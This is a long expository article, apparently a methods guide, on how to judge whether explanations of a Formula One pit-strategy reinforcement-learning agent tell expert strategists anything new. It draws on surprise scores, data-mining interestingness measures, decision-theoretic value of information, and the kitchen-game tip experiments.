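The false claims make this score hard to cheat. A strategist who says 0.9 to everything would average 0.15 bits on a list of true claims and seem to have known them all already. If half the claims were false, she would average 1.74 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit she would get by answering 0.5 throughout.

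The score also gives experts a reason to report their real beliefs, as long as researchers tell them that a lower total is better. A strategist who is 70% sure of something can expect 0.88 bits of surprise if she reports 0.7, but 1.10 bits if she exaggerates to 0.9 to appear knowledgeable.

A probability of zero would give infinite surprise, so it makes sense to limit answers to between 1% and 99%, which caps the score at 6.6 bits. Totals are misleading when claims overlap, as several of the conditions in the lap 10 tree do, because one mistaken belief then counts several times. A total could also rise just because someone split the explanation into more claims. It's safer to merge overlapping claims and report the average.

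A claim can get a high surprise score and still be false or useless. If a strategist gives a 1% chance that the agent's three quick stops at Abu Dhabi are good strategy, and someone wrongly marks the claim as correct, it scores 6.6 bits even though it is terrible advice. The agent's indifference between 11th place and last might also surprise her, but it won't affect her next decision if her car is running fourth. Investigating whether a surprising claim is true and calculating how much it improves decisions are both separate from scoring the surprise.

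### What data miners did about obvious rules

Data mining, the automated search for patterns in large databases, ran into this problem in the 1990s. *Unexpectedness as a Measure of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery* (Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin, 1997) cites an analysis of about 30,000 census records that produced more than 20,000 rules. The researchers who ran it found the rules at the top of the list obvious.

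A statistically strong pattern may be one that experts already know. Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin compare two patterns that a supermarket might find in its data: Saturday is the busiest shopping day in 98% of weeks, and when the store offers coupons on a Friday, shoppers leave them unused in 60% of weeks. A program that ranks patterns by reliability puts the Saturday pattern first, but any manager already knows it, and the coupon pattern might be a surprise.

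Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995), in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, argued that interest depends on the user as well as the data, and kept this distinction in *What makes patterns interesting in knowledge discovery systems* (1996). They separated unexpected patterns from actionable ones, which the user can act on. In their student course ratings example, if only 8% of students respond when 60% to 90% normally do, the head of department will be surprised but can't do much about it. If a popular professor gets another set of good ratings, nobody is surprised, but the head can now nominate him for a teaching award without reservations. An explanation used for assurance can likewise be actionable without being unexpected.

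To measure unexpectedness, Silberschatz and Tuzhilin add up how much a pattern changes each of the user's beliefs, as a proportion of the original degree of belief:

I = Σ |P(belief after the pattern) − P(belief before)| / P(belief before)

In one example, a user is 85% sure that instructors usually get better ratings than their courses. A new report that agrees raises the user's confidence to 89%, and one that disagrees lowers it to 79%. The formula gives the agreeing report a score of about 0.05 and the disagreeing one about 0.07.

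This differs from surprise in bits, which depends on how improbable the news was, not on how far it moved anyone's belief. In the example, the disagreeing report had a 45% chance, so it carries about 1.2 bits of surprise, but it shifts the belief by only six points. Asking experts for their probabilities again after the reveal captures both. If the racing version of a claim carries 3.3 bits of surprise for a strategist and her probability barely moves, she has understood the claim but doesn't believe it.

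Silberschatz and Tuzhilin also allow for hard beliefs, which no evidence would change. For example, if more students fill in a form than are registered for the course, the data must be wrong. Strategists have hard beliefs too. When an explanation contradicts one, the developers should check the simulator and the explanation for errors before claiming a discovery.

Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin preferred a stricter test based on logic. A rule is unexpected if its conclusion contradicts the conclusion of a belief, the rule and the belief both apply in a large enough set of cases, and the rule holds in those cases. They criticised an earlier method that compared only the wording of rules and beliefs. By that method, "women are human" differs from the belief that "men are human", although the two don't conflict. An explanation can likewise be unfamiliar without contradicting what experts believe,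 for instance if it expresses tyre wear as lap time lost when strategists think of it in laps remaining.

Their test also requires users to state exceptions. Someone who believes that birds fly doesn't expect penguins to, so the recorded belief should exclude penguins. Otherwise the program will report that penguins can't fly as a discovery. A strategist who says that a second set of soft tires is slower may be thinking only of dry races with normal wear. If so, an agent that chooses soft tires in the rain doesn't contradict her, and asking her "When would this not apply?" would reveal that.

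The weakness of both methods is that someone has to write the beliefs down first. *Mining Unexpected Rules by Pushing User Dynamics* attributes the small amount of work on subjective measures to the difficulty of modelling what users know. Asking experts for a probability on each claim is easier than asking them for a complete theory of race strategy, but it covers only the claims the researcher thought to include.

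### When experts disagree

Suppose five strategists give a claim probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and it turns out to be true. Three knew it and two were badly wrong. The group's average probability is 0.6, which scores 0.74 bits and wrongly suggests that everyone was unsure. The average of their individual scores is 1.22 bits, almost all of it from the two who were wrong. Researchers should report the individual answers, since no average can show a split like this.

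The right figure to use depends on who the explanation is for. If each strategist works alone, the two who were wrong could learn something from it. If they work as a team, they could have learned it from a colleague, so the explanation adds less. The pooled belief can be hard to beat, and an explanation that only beats a single expert may add nothing the experts couldn't learn from a short meeting. In the study by DellaVigna and Pope, the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

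Experts may also disagree because they read the claim differently. Before treating the disagreement as a difference in knowledge, the researcher should ask the two outliers what they took the claim to mean. This has to happen before they see the explanation, or hindsight will affect their answers.

### Counting insights

A list of claims can't capture a discovery that nobody anticipated, but a method from research on data visualisation can. In *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations* (2005), Saraiya, North and Duca gave each of 30 volunteers with biology degrees one of five tools for exploring data on gene activity. The volunteers talked aloud as they worked, and the researchers counted each distinct observation about the data as an insight.

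An expert biologist rated the value of each insight from 1 to 5. Noticing that one gene was high in one experiment scored 1 or 2, while an insight that confirmed, denied or created a hypothesis scored 4 or 5. The researchers also recorded how long each insight took and whether it was correct. The volunteers listed their questions about the data at the start, so the researchers could separate answers to those questions from discoveries that no one was looking for.

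Saraiya and colleagues call an insight "unexpected" if the biologist wasn't searching for it, which differs from the word's meaning in data mining. She may already have known it for years. She can also earn 4 points for confirming a hypothesis she already held. The counts are useful for comparing how much people notice with different tools, but they don't measure how much of it was new to them.

For explanations of agents, a researcher can combine the two methods. Strategists talk aloud as they explore the explanation, and someone who doesn't know which version they saw writes down each observation as a claim. If a claim was on the original list, its recorded probability is the baseline. If it wasn't, the strategist's prior belief was never recorded, and hindsight bias could distort her answer if she were asked for it now. But other strategists who haven't seen the explanation can say how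 likely they think the claim is. Their answers will show whether the observation would be news to people in her profession, though not what she believed herself.

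## Calculate how much an explanation could add to expert judgement

An explanation can surprise a strategist without changing any of her decisions. Before running a trial, researchers can calculate the most that an explanation could improve her decisions. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) do this in *Explanations are a Means to an End* using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. They argue that an explanation is valuable only if it improves results on a task that researchers have specified. A revised version with the same main title, by Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

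### The task and the ideal decision-maker

To specify a task, researchers list the available actions, the possible states of the world and a score for each action in each state. They also need to know how often each state occurs and what information accompanies it. In a simple pit stop task, the strategist can call the car in now or leave it out, and the unknown state is which choice would lead to the better finish. She scores 1 if she chooses correctly and 0 otherwise.

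A signal is any information the expert has when she decides. Her signals may include the race situation (X), the agent's recommendation (Y), the explanation (Z) and her own first judgement (H).

Hullman and colleagues then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how often each state goes with each signal. On receiving a signal, the ideal decision-maker updates the probability of every state and takes the action with the highest expected score. The average result is

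R(V) = average over signals v of [ max over actions a of E(score of a | V = v) ]

With no signal, the best option is to take the same action every time, which gives R(∅). The value of information in V is R(V) − R(∅). *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it the same way and notes that it can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the signal.

A belief can change a lot without affecting this value. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an umbrella in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. Someone loses 100 points if she gets wet and 50 if she carries the umbrella on a dry day, so she should take it only if the chance of rain is above one in three. Suppose the chance is 20% on average, 30% under clouds and 10% under a clear sky. Looking at the sky should change her forecast, but she would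 leave the umbrella at home either way, so the information has no value for this decision.

### Three values of an explanation

Hullman and colleagues define three quantities:

| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | R(X) − R(∅) | How much the details of each case could improve decisions |
| Complementary value | R(H, X) − R(H) | How much those details could add to what the expert's judgement already contains |
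| Behavioural value | Average score with the explanation − average score without it | How much the explanation changes the results of real people |

The difference between the theoretical and complementary values can be large. In one example, people estimate house prices. The year a house was built, its number of bedrooms and its building material have a theoretical value of 24.2%, measured as a reduction in average percentage error. The same details add only 9% if the ideal decision-maker already has people's own estimates. People had evidently used much of this information already, so the theoretical value overstates how much an explanation could help them.

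In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends checking the theoretical value first and the complementary value next. If either is small, the task is a poor place to test explanations. Only the behavioural value requires a trial, like those researchers have run with doctors, but the other two help to interpret its result. For example, a gain of two percentage points is most of the possible improvement if the maximum was three points, but only a small part of it if the maximum was thirty.

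The behavioural value can be negative if an explanation misleads people. It can also exceed the theoretical value, because people without the explanation may do worse than someone who takes the same action every time.

### Why an ideal decision-maker learns nothing

The first two formulas contain no Z. Hullman and colleagues left it out because a typical explanation is a calculation from the case and the recommendation, Z = E(X, Y), and they prove that such an explanation is redundant for the ideal decision-maker:

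R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

The proof compares someone who has all three signals with someone who has only X and Y. The second person can instantly calculate Z from X and Y, so they can copy any decision the first makes. The first person can ignore Z, so they can copy any decision the second makes. Their best possible scores are therefore equal.

The recommendation is redundant for the same reason, since the agent computes it from X. Hullman concludes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the task determines the best achievable score, so developers can't raise it by switching from one method of explanation to another.

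An explanation can still teach an expert something. The ideal decision-maker knows from the start how every race situation relates to every outcome, but a strategist may have watched the gap behind her car for years without noticing when it matters. The proof shows only that the benefit must come from the ways real people fall short of the ideal.

Hullman and colleagues describe two such shortcomings. Some people miss information that the case contains. A strategist with 14 inputs on her screen and a few seconds to decide may overlook one, and an explanation that points to it saves her from having to search for it. Others have the right information but choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation can help them judge whether the recommendation is correct, for example by showing that the agent gave weight to something they know is irrelevant.

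Both kinds of person need some knowledge of their own, as Chen and colleagues also concluded. A newcomer to racing would need something more direct, such as the probability that the recommendation is right.

The proof also assumes that the expert sees everything the agent sees. If the agent receives a sensor reading that her screen doesn't show, an explanation that mentions the reading gives her new facts about the case, and even an ideal decision-maker in her position could benefit.

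### Two explanations for one expert

Researchers can calculate the complementary value of a particular explanation by replacing X with Z. The value is then R(H, Z) − R(H), the improvement available to someone who has only the expert's judgement and the explanation. Guo and colleagues use this form for any signal, including an AI's predictions. An invented example shows why an explanation's accuracy alone is a poor guide to this value.

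Suppose that stopping and staying out are each correct half the time, and a strategist chooses correctly in 80% of cases. Explanation A points to the action she has already chosen, except in a random one-twelfth of cases, where it points to the other action. This could happen if the agent had learned her own rule imperfectly. Someone who followed A alone would be right in 0.8 × 11/12 + 0.2 × 1/12 = 75% of cases, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

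But the flips are independent of the right answer. When A disagrees with her, her choice is still 80% likely to be correct, so A adds nothing to her judgement and her best policy is to ignore the disagreement.

Explanation B flags 20% of the cases as unusual, for instance because traffic behind the car makes the ordinary rule unreliable, but never favours either action. She is right in 30% of the flagged cases and 92.5% of the others, which gives her usual average: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.925 = 80%. Suppose also that a flag is equally common whichever action is correct, and that she is equally reliable whichever she chooses. Someone who saw only the flag would have to guess, but anyone who also knew her choice could reverse it in flagged cases and be right in 70% of them, raising overall accuracy to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.925 = 88%.

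| Information | Accuracy without her judgement | Accuracy with her judgement | Complementary value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 80% | |
| Explanation A | 75% | 80% | 0 points |
| Explanation B | 50% | 88% | 8 points |

Guo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the task is to determine whether two coin flips landed differently. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help, but knowing both gives the answer. Developers who test each signal separately and keep only those that predict the outcome would discard explanation B and both coin flips.

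These figures assume ideal use. A real strategist doesn't know that she is usually wrong in flagged cases unless someone shows her the record. If she reversed her choice in a random half of the flagged cases, her accuracy would reach only 84%, which is half the gain that explanation B makes possible. Explanation A could lower her accuracy from 80% to 75% if she deferred to it whenever it disagreed with her.

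The value also depends on what she can do about a warning. If she had only two actions to choose from and were right in 55% of flagged cases, the flag would be worthless, because reversing her choice would make her less accurate. But if she could ask a colleague for a second analysis that was right in 75% of those cases, doing so whenever she saw the flag would raise her overall accuracy by 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.55) = 4 percentage points.

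### Estimating the value from recorded decisions

The expert baseline provides most of the data for this calculation. Guo and colleagues train one statistical model to predict the outcome from people's decisions alone, and another from those decisions plus the new signal. They use each model to choose the action with the best expected score, and the difference between the two average scores estimates the complementary value. Researchers should test both models on cases they didn't use for training, since a flexible model can memorise the training outcomes.

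The procedure can work without a huge dataset. With 200 recorded decisions, explanation B would flag about 40. If the strategist had been right in 12 of those, a rough 95% interval for her accuracy in flagged cases would be 16% to 44%, low enough to justify reversing her choices in those cases. An explanation with many possible values would need far more data.

*ComplLLM* (2026) turns the idea into a search, by training a language model to pick out signals that would improve on an existing recommendation.

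Guo and colleagues checked how well the measure predicts real improvements, using an existing dataset in which 1,088 people answered questions about art, sarcasm, cities and census records before and after seeing an AI's confidence. They calculated how much the AI could reduce people's squared error, and compared this with the actual reduction:

| Task | Calculated complementary value | Actual reduction in error |
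|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

They conclude that the measure predicts the improvement. It correctly ranks art first and sarcasm second but reverses the other two tasks, and four tasks are too few to establish much. People also gained far less than the calculated amount on every task. The measure is more useful for ruling out tasks where nothing could help than for forecasting how much people will gain.

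In their own experiment, which also tested explanations, 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one could add more to human judgement because it used two details whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants. Its complementary value was 4.61%, compared with 2.00% for the other model. Participants saw no explanation, a standard SHAP explanation, or a SHAP explanation that highlighted the details that contributed most beyond human judgement. The researchers chose the highlights using estimates that other people had made earlier. Those estimates amount to an expert baseline, though they came from members of the public.

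With the more complementary model, the highlights reduced participants' error by 6.94%, compared with 5.88% for ordinary SHAP and 5.96% for no explanation. With the less complementary model, the highlights gave the smallest reduction, 5.31%. Averaged over all explanations, the reductions for the two models did not differ significantly (6.24% and 5.96%, p = 0.555).

These results suggest that an explanation helps more when it points to information people lack, and that ordinary SHAP added nothing to the prediction here. The reported p-values for the highlights (0.002 and 0.010) overstate the evidence, because the tests treat each person's 12 estimates as independent. The researchers also built the knowledge gap into the task, and real experts may not have such an obvious one.

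### When random highlights help

Hullman and colleagues also reanalysed two tasks from earlier studies of explanations. In deception detection, people decided whether a review was genuine or fake. Some saw heatmaps highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's prediction, while others saw either similar reviews or randomly highlighted words. In sentiment classification, people decided whether a review was positive or negative, again with highlighted words. The score in both tasks was the share of reviews people classified correctly.

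In deception detection, even the random heatmaps came with a gain of 0.07, or seven more correct answers per hundred. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, and the readers already had the full text, so something else must have caused the gain. The highlights may have made people read more closely or follow the AI more readily, as the empty explanations in the salad experiment seem to have done.

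*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists both of the original studies in a review of explanations and decisions. In deception detection, people with explanations did not outperform the AI alone, which would fit with their being more ready to follow it. In sentiment classification, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, but they also did so when they saw only its recommendation and confidence, without explanations.

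If the original researchers had done the calculation in advance, they could have learned whether a better reading of the reviews would improve accuracy enough to justify a study. They still would not have known which explanation would work best, because the ceiling is the same for real heatmaps, random heatmaps and similar reviews. The calculation would also have given them no reason to expect real highlights to add facts that random ones didn't, since both only mark words the reader can already see.

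### Does the expert have to be able to check the advice?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only so far as they let people verify the AI's advice. In their main example, an AI predicts that a maze has a way out, and a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the route, she can check it in seconds by following it with her finger. She can then catch the AI's mistakes and solve only those mazes herself, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

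Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from published studies. In all five cases where the explanation allowed people to check the answer, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but they did equally well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. Whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement, so knowing the results could have influenced the labels.

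Hullman and colleagues reply that verification is necessary only for people with no knowledge of the task. An expert can compare the agent's reasons with her own understanding and learn something about the case, even if the explanation doesn't prove the answer. Whether she benefits depends on how well her understanding matches the explanation and on where her reasoning goes wrong.

Explanation B supports their side in principle, because the flag could raise the strategist's accuracy by eight points without proving that stopping is right or wrong. Fok and Weld might answer that the flag lets her partly check her own judgement, since they treat verification as a matter of degree.

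Part of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Fok and Weld's standard is complementary performance, which means that a person with an AI does better than either does alone. Complementary value only requires an improvement on what the expert's judgement already contains. If the agent alone were right 90% of the time, raising the strategist's accuracy from 80% to 88% would show complementary value but not complementary performance. Fok and Weld also limit their claim to single decisions, and say that explanations may be better suited to discovering new knowledge.

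Fok and Weld's doubts still apply to much of race strategy. They consider a harder maze with three exits, in which the AI says which exit is closest and draws the route to it. They predict that this route won't help because the person can't tell whether the routes to the other two exits are shorter, but drawing the shortest route to each exit would solve the problem. An explanation of why the agent stayed out on lap 10 is like the single route. A strategist would get closer to checking the decision if she saw the expected finish for staying out and for each choice of tyre. Even then, a safety car could make a good decision look bad, and they acknowledge that chance limits how useful any check can be.

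### Where the calculation can mislead

Few race situations are identical across all 14 of the agent's inputs, and a model that has seen each situation only once can appear to predict every answer correctly. Hullman and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar cases and choosing groups for which the score on new data stays close to the score on the data used to form them. Because grouping discards detail, someone who sees the full case might score above the estimated maximum, so the researchers advise showing participants the grouped version as well. That would be awkward for strategists, who are used to considering a specific race rather than an average of several.

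Experts also know things that no dataset contains. For example, a driver may say over the radio that his tyres feel worse than the data indicate. If X leaves this out, R(X) isn't a limit on what the strategist can achieve. Hullman and colleagues assume that whatever an expert knows will show in her judgements, but a choice between stopping and staying out doesn't show how sure she was. If she was already unsure about the same cases that explanation B flags, she would learn nothing from B, but an analysis of her choices alone would still credit B with the full eight points. Researchers should therefore record her probabilities as well as her choices.

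Guo and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they applied their method to chest X-rays. For the calculation, they used software to reduce each radiologist's written report to labels such as positive, negative or uncertain. They found that each of five AI models could add to the reports in diagnosing heart problems, and that the reports could add to every model. However, any subtlety lost in the labelling would make the models seem to add more to the reports than they did.

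The result can also depend on how researchers score mistakes. Missing a good moment to stop may lose more places than stopping too early, or the reverse. If it's unclear how to weight these mistakes, Hullman and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of weights and reporting the lowest value. Participants in a trial should know how they will be scored, because otherwise they may do well at a different task from the one the researchers are scoring.

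Pit stops are also hard to score because nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. A race shows only what followed the team's choice, and the result depends on dozens of later decisions. With a simulator, researchers can start from the same situation many times, try each action, let a fixed policy make the later decisions and compare the average finishes. They shouldn't use the agent's own Q-values as the answers, since that would assume the agent is right. Even separate simulations may share the errors the agent learned.

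Past races avoid the simulator's faults but are harder to interpret. Strategists call a stop when they expect it to help, so cars that stopped on lap 14 were probably in different situations from those that stayed out. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences that the data record, as long as teams sometimes took each option in similar situations. In Bahrain, every first stop came between laps 9 and 17, so those records can't show what a stop on lap 5 would have achieved. Hullman and colleagues accept that the past may be a poor guide for some decisions, such as whether to invest in an unusual start-up. The same could apply to an agent's most original strategies, because no team has tried them.

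## Select explanations of where the agent departs from expert practice

Researchers can use the possible gain to judge whether an explanation is worth building, but not to decide what to put in it. Many explanations are meant to cover the agent's whole policy. The Formula One agent and a strategist both keep the car out on most laps, so an accurate account of the agent's whole policy would mostly describe decisions they share.

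The alternative is to explain only the situations where the agent would act differently from the expert. Researchers can find these by checking what the agent would have done at each recorded expert decision. There may be hundreds of differences, so they also need a rule for choosing among them. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) developed such a rule and tested it on more than 2,300 people who played a kitchen management game.

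### Searching for the most useful tip

The player has to complete four burger orders in as few time steps as possible. Someone must chop the meat for each burger, then cook it, then plate it. The player assigns these jobs to three virtual workers, who take different numbers of steps:

| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

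Players don't see these numbers and have to discover them by trying out assignments. They can also leave a worker idle until a more suitable job comes up. A perfect player finishes in 20 steps. In the disrupted version, the chef leaves and the best possible result is 34 steps.

Bastani and colleagues first recorded people playing without advice to get samples of the human policy, π_H. A tip, ρ, is a rule of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". Someone who adopts the tip follows it when the condition holds and otherwise plays as before. The best tip is the one that gives this combined policy the highest expected return.

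Testing every possible tip on people would be too expensive, so the researchers estimated the effect of each one from the records. They trained an agent to play the game and used it to estimate Q*(s, a), the Q-value of each action under optimal play. For k recorded games, the estimated gain from a tip is

G(ρ) = (1/k) × sum over all recorded steps of [ Q*(s, action with the tip) − Q*(s, action the player took) ]

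The difference is zero wherever the tip doesn't apply or the player already did what it recommends. A tip that repeats common practice therefore scores close to zero, however important the action is. *Learning Best Practices* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives an example: if most players learn on their own not to give the server a long cooking job, the algorithm will search for a less obvious rule.

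The formula assumes that a tip won't greatly change which situations people get into. That assumption can fail, because someone who follows a new rule may reach situations the records don't cover and play badly there. Bastani and colleagues say they saw no substantial shift in practice.

They also narrowed the search in several ways. They used only the weakest quarter of players, who had the most to gain, although using everyone produced the same tips. They dropped rules that applied in under 10% of recorded states, because the estimates for those rules were unreliable, and rules that the trained agent itself broke more than half the time. They also merged rules about individual burgers into short statements such as "server should cook twice". People in pilot studies could not use combinations of tips, even when these were part of an optimal strategy.

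### Common disagreements can be trivial

Choosing what to explain by how often the agent and the expert disagree ignores how much each disagreement matters. Suppose researchers have 1,000 recorded pit stop decisions. In 300 of them, the agent would have chosen a different tyre, for an average gain of 0.01 places. In 20 others, it would have stopped a lap earlier, for an average gain of 0.5 places. The tyre choices are worth 3 places in total and the earlier stops are worth 10, although the tyre disagreement is 15 times as common.

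Bastani and colleagues tested this with a frequency-based algorithm. It replaces Q* with a count of how often the optimal policy takes each action in each state, so it favours common actions regardless of their value. In the disrupted kitchen it selected "sous-chef should plate twice". This correctly describes the optimal policy, but plating is quick and comes late in the game.

Cooking causes the main delay. If the server never cooked, the sous-chef would need 32 steps for cooking alone, leaving only 2 of the game's 34 steps for anything else. The main algorithm selected "server should cook twice", which players are unlikely to think of themselves when they have just learned that the server is a terrible cook.

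### The randomised experiments

The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. The initial records came from 183 people who played the full kitchen three times and another 172 who played it twice and then played the disrupted kitchen four times. Afterwards, these players voted for the tip they thought would help future players most, from a list of 13 or 14 that always included the algorithm's choice.

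New players then took part in the main experiments, 1,317 in the full kitchen and 1,011 in the disrupted one. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the algorithm's tip, the frequency-based tip, the tip with the most votes or no tip. They had preregistered their plan, with performance in the last round as a main outcome.

The averages below come from the *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*. Bastani and colleagues did not publish the intervals, which are calculated here from these averages and their t statistics.

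| Kitchen | Tip | Source of the tip | Average steps in last round | Steps saved by the algorithm's tip (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Chef should never plate | Algorithm | 22.99 | |
| Full | Strategically leave some workers idle | Players' vote | 24.06 | 1.07 (0.49 to 1.65) |
| Full | Chef should chop once | Frequency | 24.04 | 1.05 (0.56 to 1.54) |
| Full | None | | 23.86 | 0.87 (0.48 to 1.26) |
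| Disrupted | Server should cook twice | Algorithm | 37.14 | |
| Disrupted | Server should cook once | Players' vote | 37.62 | 0.48 (0.11 to 0.85) |
| Disrupted | Sous-chef should plate twice | Frequency | 38.37 | 1.23 (0.90 to 1.56) |
| Disrupted | None | | 37.82 | 0.68 (0.37 to 0.99) |

The algorithm's tip beat every alternative in both kitchens, but the average savings were small. In the disrupted kitchen, people without a tip finished 3.82 steps behind a perfect player, and the tip removed about 18% of that gap. The algorithm had predicted a larger average saving of 1.8 steps, assuming everyone would follow the tip.

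The groups differed much more clearly in the share of people who played perfectly. In the last round of the disrupted kitchen, 19% of those with the algorithm's tip played perfectly, finishing in 34 steps, compared with less than 1% in every other group. In the full kitchen, 35% of those with the tip played perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. The tip seems to have helped a minority a great deal and many others very little.

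The article and its appendix disagree on two results. The article gives an average of 22.5 steps for the algorithm's tip in the full kitchen, but the appendix gives 22.99. The article also reports that the players' tips consistently improved performance over having no tip, but in the appendix, people with the players' tip were 0.2 steps slower in the full kitchen than people with no tip. Neither discrepancy changes which tip did best.

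A more serious concern is that the analysis of the main experiments excludes 35% of the 2,025 people who attempted the full kitchen and 49% of the 1,965 who attempted the disrupted one. Reasons included failing an attention check and taking more than 45 steps to finish a round. All the groups played over the same period, which protects against changes in who signed up. But if a confusing tip led to more exclusions, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable, and the appendix does not give the number of exclusions for each tip.

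### A popular tip can be a restatement

In the disrupted kitchen, 28% of voters chose "server should cook once" and 24% chose "server should never cook", but the server cooks twice in the optimal policy. The best players favored the same tip as the other players. Comparing practitioners' decisions with a better policy is therefore more useful than asking them what advice would help most, at least when the best strategy is counter-intuitive.

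The winning tip also mostly described what players would have done anyway. Players who saw it had the server cook exactly once at about the same rate as players who saw no tip. Those who saw the tip liked it, and more players followed it than followed the algorithm's. If the researchers had judged the tips by approval or compliance, they would have picked it over the algorithm's.

The frequency-based tip was true, but people who saw it in the disrupted kitchen did 0.55 steps worse than people who saw no tip. Bastani and colleagues think these people couldn't work out how to fit it into the rest of their strategy. People who learned that the server should cook twice also tended to discover that the sous-chef should plate twice and that the server should chop once, which no group had been told. Those who started with the plating tip did not discover the cooking rule.

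In a follow-up with 1,496 people in the disrupted kitchen, the researchers tried to get more players to follow the algorithm's tip. Paying players to follow it for two rounds raised compliance by 18% in the last round, after the payments had stopped, but saved only 0.4 steps. The reported p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, and a 95% interval would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.82 steps. Combining payment with a message that top players used the tip raised compliance by 13% and saved just 0.01 steps. Getting an expert to carry out a recommended action may not be enough, because she also needs to know how it changes the decisions around it.

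### From online players to professionals

The experiments show that the selection method can find something useful that people don't easily discover themselves. Even the most experienced participants had played only a handful of rounds, so it remains unclear how much the method would help professionals.

Professionals would probably gain less. The algorithm estimated that its tip for the disrupted kitchen would save the weakest quarter of players 4.4 steps, but the average player only 1.8. Experts who have worked on a problem for years may already have found most of the simple rules.

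Experts may also be harder to convince. After only two rounds with the chef, many players rejected the idea of letting the server cook. One wrote that they first ignored the tip because it "seemed counter intuitive", but tried it when they got into trouble and did better. Compliance more than doubled over four rounds as people tested the advice. The game has no randomness, so they could replay the same kitchen and see whether the tip worked. A strategist can't repeat a race, so she would need a simulator to test a tip this way.

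The method also requires knowing the optimal policy, which isn't possible in a typical workplace. Bastani and colleagues could compute it for the game they chose, so they knew that the agent was right when it disagreed with people. In race strategy, the agent may be the one making the mistake. Evidence about real experts has to come from other work, such as the study in which chess grandmasters learned concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero.

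### Choosing by contrast without explaining by contrast

A contrastive explanation describes the agent by comparing it with a policy the reader already knows, for instance "it does what you would do, except when the car ahead is within four seconds". In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found no general advantage for this kind of explanation, although it seems like an obvious way to save an expert's time.

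In one experiment, people used decision trees to predict how an agent called Bob would move through a maze. They had first memorised the policy of another player, Alice, who moved up in one half of the maze, moved down in the other, and stayed put if blocked. Every path in a complete tree ended in a move, while some paths in a contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice".

The researchers recruited 87 people through Mechanical Turk and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions. The remaining 51 each answered four questions with each type of tree. Small trees had four or five endings and large ones had nine or ten. Accuracy was generally high and did not differ significantly between the two types, so the main measure was how long people took:

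| Size of the trees | Faster explanation |
|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference, though complete trees tended to be faster (p = 0.052) |
| Both large | Complete |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) |

Contrastive trees did no better than complete trees, even when they were about half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have taken extra effort. However, they tested whether referring to her policy made a difference and found no significant effect (p = 0.60), so this may not be the whole reason. They also note that their complete trees all fitted on a screen, and that contrastive trees might do better against much larger ones.

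These results are compatible with the kitchen experiments, which used contrast for a different purpose. Bastani and colleagues compared the human and optimal policies to choose a tip, but the tip itself, "Server should cook twice", didn't mention what the player would otherwise have done. Narayanan and colleagues tested contrast in the wording of explanations, on a task where people had to predict the agent's behavior everywhere, including where it agreed with Alice. The kitchen experiments also didn't compare a tip with an explanation of the whole policy, so they can't show that contrastive explanations are better than complete ones.

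It is safer to use an expert's decisions to choose what to explain, and then state the agent's action outright, than to describe that action by reference to her habits. Her habits might be easier to use as a reference than a rule she memorised a few minutes ago, but they are often hard to put into words, and "as you would normally do" means something different to each strategist.

### Showing where two policies disagree

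Researchers can also show examples of disagreement instead of stating a rule. *'I Don't Think So'* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) presents a method that does this for two learned agents. According to Narayanan and colleagues, people were better at choosing the stronger agent when they saw a summary of the differences than when they saw a complete summary of each agent. Choosing between two agents depends entirely on where they differ, so it makes sense that showing the differences helped there and not in the maze.

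A summary of this kind could show a race strategist a situation from a past race, what the agent would do, what she would do, and how the next few laps usually unfold in each case. A researcher would pick the situations where the two choices lead to the most different finishes.

A researcher can run an agent in any situation but can't ask a strategist about thousands of them. One solution is to train a model to imitate her recorded decisions, use it to find likely disagreements, and ask her about a few dozen of those. Her answers are needed because the imitation will be least reliable in unusual situations, which is also where the agent is most likely to seem to differ from her. If she would have done the same as the agent, the example only restates what she already does, and the researcher can drop it.

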